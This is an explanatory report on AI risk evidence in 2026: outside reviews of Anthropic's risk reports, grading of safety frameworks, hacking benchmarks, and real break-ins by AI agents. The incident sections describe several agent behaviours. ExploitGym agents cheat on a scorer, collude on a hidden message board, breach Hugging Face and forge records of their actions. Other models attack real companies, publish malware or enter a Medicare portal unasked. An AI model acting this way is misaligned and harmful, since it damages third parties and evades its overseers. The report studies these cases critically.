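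A developer that runs out of hard tests has to rely more on judgment, and careful people can then disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, so agreeing that the risk was low doesn't settle whether Anthropic missed one.

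Even a good test can give very different results depending on how testers combine the scores. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, took questions from 19 public safety tests, reworded them in several ways and placed them in simulated work settings. They gave each of 18 models a score out of 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour. Scores were 14 to 37 points lower when they counted only each model's worst response to each question than when they took the average.

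Counting only the worst response makes sense when testing for misuse, because a criminal can keep rephrasing a request until one version works. But it makes any model look worse. A human check also found that about one in six of the sampled reworded questions no longer tested the same harm as the original, so part of the drop in scores may come from the rewording.

### METR's review of Anthropic

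In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment across a model's behaviour. It also argued that if a model were misaligned in a less sweeping way, monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe.

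On October 20, METR published a response by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

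The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic can rely on its models being too weak to cause a catastrophe only until it builds one that is capable enough. It will then have to depend on its monitoring and alignment training, the parts of its case that METR found less convincing.

METR's review has limits too. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, described their review as "relatively lightweight", and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says it did not change its conclusions. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

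Outside reviewers can see evidence that the public can't, but they aren't always allowed to publish it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

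Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. An auditor needs clear claims to check and an agreed way to check them. Companies rarely make such claims about loss of control, and nobody has a settled method for testing whether a model might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

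### Grading the companies' rules

Outsiders can also grade the promises a company makes before any testing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially without inventing anything new.

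Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to give a maximum probability for a given amount of harm, but the frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable meaning. OpenAI, for example, promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Two people could agree that a risk was small enough while one meant a chance of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000.

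Many of the frameworks were also vague about what the company would do, using phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. The vagueness matters more now that laws refer to the frameworks. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but vague wording makes a framework hard to violate.

The scores are limited because they measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The graders had to use their own judgment, and their criteria follow an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the graders. The frameworks have also changed since 2025. The finding about missing probabilities depends less on the graders' judgment and criteria, because anyone can check whether a document contains a number.

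The argument for qualitative judgment is that nobody has good numbers. Airlines can learn from decades of flights and accidents, but a new AI model has no track record and may have abilities no earlier model had. A probability based on guesswork could look much more exact than it is. METR's work at Anthropic partly supports this argument, because much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

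Companies also want room to change course. Anthropic dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the looser commitments as necessary for flexibility. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while the science is so uncertain, but point out that it leaves outsiders unable to judge a company's plans before the danger arrives.

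A company that is too uncertain to give a precise figure could still publish a wide range and explain how it got there. OpenAI already says it estimates the probability of harm for three of the four risks in its May 2026 framework. If it also stated the highest probability it would accept, outsiders could compare its estimates with that limit, and would notice if OpenAI later raised the limit to accommodate a new model.

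## Hacking: what AI systems can do

In lists of dangerous AI capabilities, hacking means breaking into computer systems and using that access to steal, disrupt or take control. Shevlane and colleagues' entry on cyber-offence covers finding flaws, exploiting them, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading detection. In 2026 the best AI models scored very highly on tests of the first three, but they have made less progress at evading detection.

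### The parts of an attack

A thief who wants to rob a bank through its computers starts by finding a flaw, a mistake in the software that lets an outsider do something its makers didn't intend. The thief then needs an exploit, a working way to use the flaw to gain access. The first machine the thief controls probably isn't the one that handles payments, so the thief has to move through the bank's network to reach it. At any point the bank's security staff may notice and shut the thief out.

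Finding flaws takes skill and a great deal of time, because nobody can closely read every line of a large program. AI models save time by searching many parts of a program at once. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran its model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

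Building an exploit takes rare skill. Many software flaws only crash a program, and few people can turn one into control of a well-protected machine. A capable model makes that skill available to people who don't have it. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

Exploits for flaws that are already public matter too. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that much real-world harm comes from flaws for which a fix exists but some users haven't installed it. The fix shows attackers where the flaw was. A bank that takes a month to install updates is fairly safe if attackers need two months to build an exploit, but it is exposed for about four weeks if they need only a day.

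Moving through a network takes skill and sustained attention, since an intruder may have to make dozens of decisions over hours or weeks. So a small criminal group can attack only a few networks at a time. If a model can do the work, the group can run many copies of it, limited mainly by the price of computing power.

Automation probably helps intruders least with staying unnoticed, because working quickly may set off more alarms and defenders can automate their monitoring too. But detection also deters attackers less when each attack takes little effort. A human team that spends months on one bank loses a great deal if the bank catches it, while a group running hundreds of automated attacks can still succeed if most of them fail.

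### Puzzles and timed tasks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts.

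These challenges mostly test one skill at a time. They also always have a solution, so the model has reason to keep looking, whereas an attacker facing a real system doesn't know whether there is a way in.

To compare models with people, the institute estimates how long an expert would need for each task in a set of short hacking tasks. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

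In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The tasks were too easy to measure how much better. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

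The estimates apply only to problems like those in the test, so they don't show that Mythos Preview can do anything an expert can do in a working day. Models struggle with some tasks that people can do quickly. The evidence for rapid improvement is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of hours, partly because METR found a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, for software tasks in general.

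### Reproducing and exploiting known flaws

Other tests use flaws that people have already found and fixed. In CyberGym, for example, a model gets descriptions of 1,507 past flaws and has to make each affected program crash. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports June scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialised for security work, and 83.8% for Mythos 5. A crash proves that a model can reach a flaw, but not that an attacker could do much with it.

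Two newer tests require working exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from both, which Anthropic and the tests' academic designers produced together. ExploitBench uses 41 old flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in browsers such as Chrome. Mythos Preview could run code of its choice throughout V8 for 21 of them. No other model did this with the standard tools, though one did it twice with its own special tools.

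ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way, while Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months earlier, exploited 15. The test's standard version turns off some of the protections that real software would have.

GPT-6 Astra later got full marks on ExploitBench. On the version that OpenAI rebuilt with more recent flaws, it scored only 39.0%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the Italian technology site noze. The lower score is probably a better guide to how Astra would do with a newly disclosed flaw.

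Astra also exploited 42.4% of the flaws in the ExploitGym test. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the test's designers think only 60% to 70% of the flaws can be exploited. If OpenAI used the standard version of the test, Astra exploited roughly two-thirds of the exploitable ones.

### Attacks on simulated company networks

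The most realistic public tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten and also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment.

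Both ranges are easier to attack than a typical well-run company. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers built in a series of flaws for it to find. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks.

The AI Security Institute then built a harder cyber range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an imaginary company doing sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months on it, working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The designers followed good security practice and did not deliberately leave a way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

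The institute published the results on December 1. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous generation, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power.

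This is stronger evidence than the earlier ranges gave, because the models had to find a route that the designers didn't know existed. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that no security team was watching the network. The institute also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer would find it much harder to get the same help.

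Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, separately tests some of the skills that a cyber range combines. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged 100% on individual challenges in attacking networks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. Astra scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol. A model that fails about half of its evasion challenges could have serious trouble in a monitored network.

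Irregular also found that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra, since the two may have tested it on different targets. But anyone who sees only the rating will probably overestimate how easily Astra can break into the best-protected systems.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found

A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has found, so searching for unknown flaws avoids one of the main problems with the other tests. The results are hard to turn into a score, though, because nobody knows how many flaws there are to find.

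In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, where automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model's hacking ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, rather than from training specifically to hack.

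Finding a flaw did not always lead to an attack. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be difficult to exploit. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs separate, but couldn't build a working exploit for it.

Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, with up to $100 million of free use. The company expected other developers to reach the same level before long, and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as they could first. It also thought its own safeguards weren't good enough, and in May it wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model.

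Anthropic has since loosened the restriction. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals who qualify, and all three include a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

Restricting one company's model gives defenders only limited time. In a comparison published in July, the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute said open-weight models might take longer to match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

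Fixing flaws has been slower than finding them. By late May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also searched more than a thousand open-source projects, which make their code public and are often maintained by volunteers. It had reported about 530 serious flaws to these projects, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

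A model's count of the flaws it finds needs checking. According to the same update, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its open-source findings as serious. Anthropic and outside security firms had examined 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. If the rest were similar, there would still be nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

### Was Mythos Preview really better?

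Some security experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. Anthropic kept details of unfixed flaws secret because publishing them would help attackers. It did publish cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, so it could later prove it had them in April.

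The evidence on Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws is mixed. Epoch AI calculated that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations rose after the model's release, to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws, and an older model might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a data-transfer program that other AI tools had already examined. The program's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was much better than those tools.

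Anthropic has a stronger case on exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Schneier may be right that finding flaws was nothing new, but Mythos Preview made a larger advance in exploiting them, which an attacker also has to do.

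### New results in cryptography

The flaws described so far are programming mistakes. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them, can also have flaws in its design. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found a design flaw in HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review.

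The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. It halved HAWK's effective key strength, so HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had thought. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from about 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of roughly 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions remained impractical, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems.

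One Anthropic researcher worked with the model and mostly helped manage the project. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The result is therefore good evidence that an AI system can contribute original work in a field with few experts.

The attack on HAWK was also unusually easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, notes that anyone can run the code against a weakened version of HAWK to see whether it works. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a deliberately weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The improvement took the model a week to produce, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

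On December 2, US security agencies announced that several AI companies had discovered weaknesses in "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not consider this an immediate and widespread threat.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had discovered on its own, while testing models it had not released, that some of the internet's cryptography is weaker than people had believed. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have been there all along. They don't affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers, and the companies urged everyone to move to those standards sooner. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

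The companies have not published their methods, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are, but their new timetable suggests that they take the problem seriously. A flaw of this kind could be harder to deal with than an ordinary software mistake, because users may have to replace the whole method of protection. Even then, information that someone copied under the old protection would remain at risk.

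### From tests to defended systems

Test scores can make models look more dangerous than they are. None of the AI Security Institute's published ranges has had security staff trying to stop the intruder, and in the first two, models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Tests based on known flaws also give the model the flaw to exploit, so it doesn't have to find one. Models can also get high scores by cheating, without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. In July the AI Security Institute reported finding models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

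There are also good reasons to think the scores are too low. To keep its timed tasks comparable, the institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It allows 100 million on its ranges, and the newest models were still improving when they reached that limit. A determined attacker could use far more. The HAWK project cost about 2,000 times as much as the fastest run on Zero Energy.

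Models can also fail by giving up. When Anthropic first asked for a better attack on weakened AES, the model insisted that the task was impossible and barely tried. It succeeded only after a researcher told it to keep looking for something new.

Most of these tests also measure a model working alone, but a criminal group could supply a stolen password or help when the model got stuck. The group could also target careless companies instead of well-defended ones, so a model could do a lot of damage without being able to beat the best security teams.

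Evidence from real systems is limited. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several models to look for security flaws in a working copy of its own research platform. The models found a previously unknown flaw that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, but the institute's staff directed the search and nobody was trying to stop it. Mythos reportedly broke into nearly all of the US National Security Agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test, but that claim rests on a senator's account of what a general had told him, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

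The scores probably understate what skilled criminals could do to a poorly defended company with an unrestricted model. For a bank with up-to-date software and alert security staff, they are probably too high, because the models have had little testing against active defenders and still do poorly at evading detection. The AI Security Institute plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges, which would test much more directly how models perform against such defenses.

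## Real break-ins, and how hacking could become a catastrophe

AI systems have already broken into real computers, sometimes for spies or criminals and sometimes without anyone telling them to. None of the well-documented cases killed anyone or shut down a vital service. The argument that hacking could cause a catastrophe therefore depends partly on older attacks, in which people caused blackouts and billions of dollars of damage without AI.

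### Spies and criminals

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed this activity to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the victims.

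Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical data for others to check its account.

In February 2026 Amazon's security team described a much less skilled attacker, a Russian-speaking person or small group who seemed to be after money. The attacker used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. Amazon discovered the campaign after finding a server where the attacker kept tools and plans. When a network was well defended, the attacker usually gave up and tried an easier one.

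AI let the spies attack more organisations with fewer people, and it let the criminal work on a scale that once required a team. Neither case shows AI getting an attacker past strong defences.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious known case of AI systems hacking without instructions began in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another.

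Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave each other notes on an internal service for downloading software.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

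Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and believed that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the right flaw. They hoped private data on Hugging Face would contain clues to how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack.

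The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the hidden text, so they could have got full marks with the answers they already had, without breaking into another company.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

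OpenAI's agents also got into four accounts on other online services, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The agents did little damage compared with the access they had. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace passwords, but the agents don't seem to have tried to destroy anything there. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agents gave a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

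Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its AI-assisted monitoring and shut the agents out on July 13. It disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then asked whether the attack had affected it. On July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers.

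OpenAI could have found out much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July, OpenAI wiped the message board while repairing the service, without understanding what the board was for. The agents had built a new one by July 8.

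### Why the agents did it

OpenAI blames four habits: cheating for a higher score, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. Training may have encouraged the cheating. In one case, an agent exploited a flaw to copy the program it was supposed to recreate, and received a high reward for it.

The company also says that its usual protections would have helped. In later tests, a model's tendency to attack the surrounding computers fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had studied this incident while improving the monitoring, which made the test favourable, and the next incident may look different.

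Wijk and colleagues give a more detailed and less reassuring account of the agents' motives. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer, but 66 also showed a broader interest in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that could only benefit the others.

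The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should continue anyway because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part. Another agent, which had helped lead the break-in, vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering.

No agent tried to warn a human, and at most six considered it. The agents often wrote about avoiding automated security checks, but seldom about hiding from people. About 7% of the transcripts contained forged records of the agents' actions. All the forgeries the investigators found were small experiments, apparently meant to help fool the scorer.

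The report has important gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove confidential information. They did not examine how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The logs were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

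### Other break-ins without instructions

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. It found three incidents in July and a fourth in August, all in tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its later assessment describe what the models reached:

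- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data, and deleted some records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library used by programmers. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
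- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after trying and failing to abandon its task.

When Anthropic first reported the incidents, neither of the two victims it had reached had noticed the break-ins, so we can't rely on victims' reports to judge how common such break-ins are. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

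Anthropic changed its explanation between July and September. At first it thought the incidents were mainly operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now says the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

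In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still high for a system that might have access to real computers.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident on August 4. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta has also said its AI hacked a real system during testing, Axios reported.

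Google confirmed a similar incident in September. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini models got into three companies' servers in May but reportedly took no information. Until September, Google had been one of the few leading AI developers with no such lapse to disclose, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). The testing company Irregular ran the tests in both the Google and Anthropic cases, so the incidents at these two developers are not independent evidence of how often such accidents happen.

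The Australian case is different because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

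OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of old agent runs. It told the Australian government on September 10 by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for nine days. Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

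### How worrying the incidents are

No published investigation has found an AI system trying to take power from people. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to escape oversight in its four incidents. The models were trying to finish an exercise or a piece of research, and gave too little weight to the harm they might cause.

The Hugging Face agents fit this description less well. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access because these might be useful to the group. Bostrom and others have long predicted that AI systems would seek resources because resources help with almost any goal. But these agents' goals were modest. One of the main coordinators seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when the attack revealed nothing about the test.

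OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" because its models worked around technical controls and took dangerous actions that no human had directed. It paused some of its training in response. It expects other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to have similar abilities soon.

Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, is more sceptical. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, he describes the Hugging Face breach as "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He argues that the basic security practices of the past three decades still determine whether an attack succeeds.

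McKerchar is right about much of the evidence. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and other basic mistakes, and a properly isolated test would have prevented all four of the company's incidents. The Hugging Face case is harder to dismiss this way, because OpenAI had tried to contain those agents and they got out by finding flaws nobody knew about. McKerchar also wrote before Anthropic revised its explanation and the Medicare breach became public.

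The Medicare breach did little damage, but it is the most relevant case for judging ordinary use, because OpenAI's agent broke into a government system while looking up health statistics. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The breach shows that a capable model can start hacking outside a hacking test, though not that ordinary chatbots will do the same, since the agent lacked a public model's usual safeguards.

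### From hacking to mass harm

All these incidents are a long way from a catastrophe. The argument that hacking could cause one has four premises:

1. Attackers can reach systems that people depend on, such as electricity, water and hospitals.
2. They can disable many of these systems at once and keep them disabled.
3. This causes physical damage, either to equipment or to people who lose the service.
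4. Recovery fails, or takes so long that huge numbers of people suffer.

Three older cases help test these premises. Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. In December 2015 and December 2016, hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine. In June 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world. The United States has charged Russian military intelligence officers over both blackouts and NotPetya.

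**Attackers can reach critical systems.** All three attacks support this premise. Stuxnet even got into a plant that wasn't connected to the internet. But governments were almost certainly behind all three, and the attacks took a great deal of skilled work. The hackers behind the 2015 blackout had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months. AI could let many more attackers reach critical systems by doing work that would otherwise require experts.

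**The attack is simultaneous and lasting.** The evidence is mixed. The 2015 attackers hit three regional power companies within about half an hour and cut off roughly 225,000 customers, but power was back within six hours. The 2016 attack cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's power supply for around an hour. NotPetya struck companies in dozens of countries on the same day, and some needed weeks to recover.

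NotPetya spread so widely because offices everywhere use the same software, but industrial equipment varies much more from place to place. Stuxnet infected around 100,000 computers but did its damage at Natanz, because its makers had designed it for the equipment there. An attacker who wanted to damage a hundred power stations might have to study each one separately.

AI could weaken that protection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided the work among hundreds of copies, shared what they learned and replaced failed approaches quickly. A similar group could study many power stations at the same time, but it would also generate a lot of activity that defenders could detect. Forlini reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed, and the company's monitoring detected the intrusion within days.

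Stuxnet showed that software can destroy machinery when it ruined what were probably about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. In Ukraine, the 2015 attackers disabled some control devices but did no lasting damage to the main power equipment. A later analysis by the security company Dragos suggested that the 2016 attackers tried and failed to cause physical destruction. NotPetya destroyed data but did not damage machinery.

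A cyberattack can kill people without breaking any machines, because a long power cut can stop hospitals, heating and water pumps. But the power cut has to last longer than the fuel for emergency generators, so the harm depends heavily on how long recovery takes.

The premise that recovery fails is the weakest, because the victims recovered in all three cases. Iran replaced its broken centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. Ukrainian crews drove to substations and turned the power back on by hand, although the companies had trouble with their control systems for months. After NotPetya, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days.

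Some of this was luck. Maersk needed a copy of the data that controlled access to its network, and NotPetya had wiped every copy except one on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had happened to disconnect. Operators could still run Ukraine's grid by hand, which might be much harder on more automated grids. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace, so destroying many at once could cause a blackout that reinstalling software would not end.

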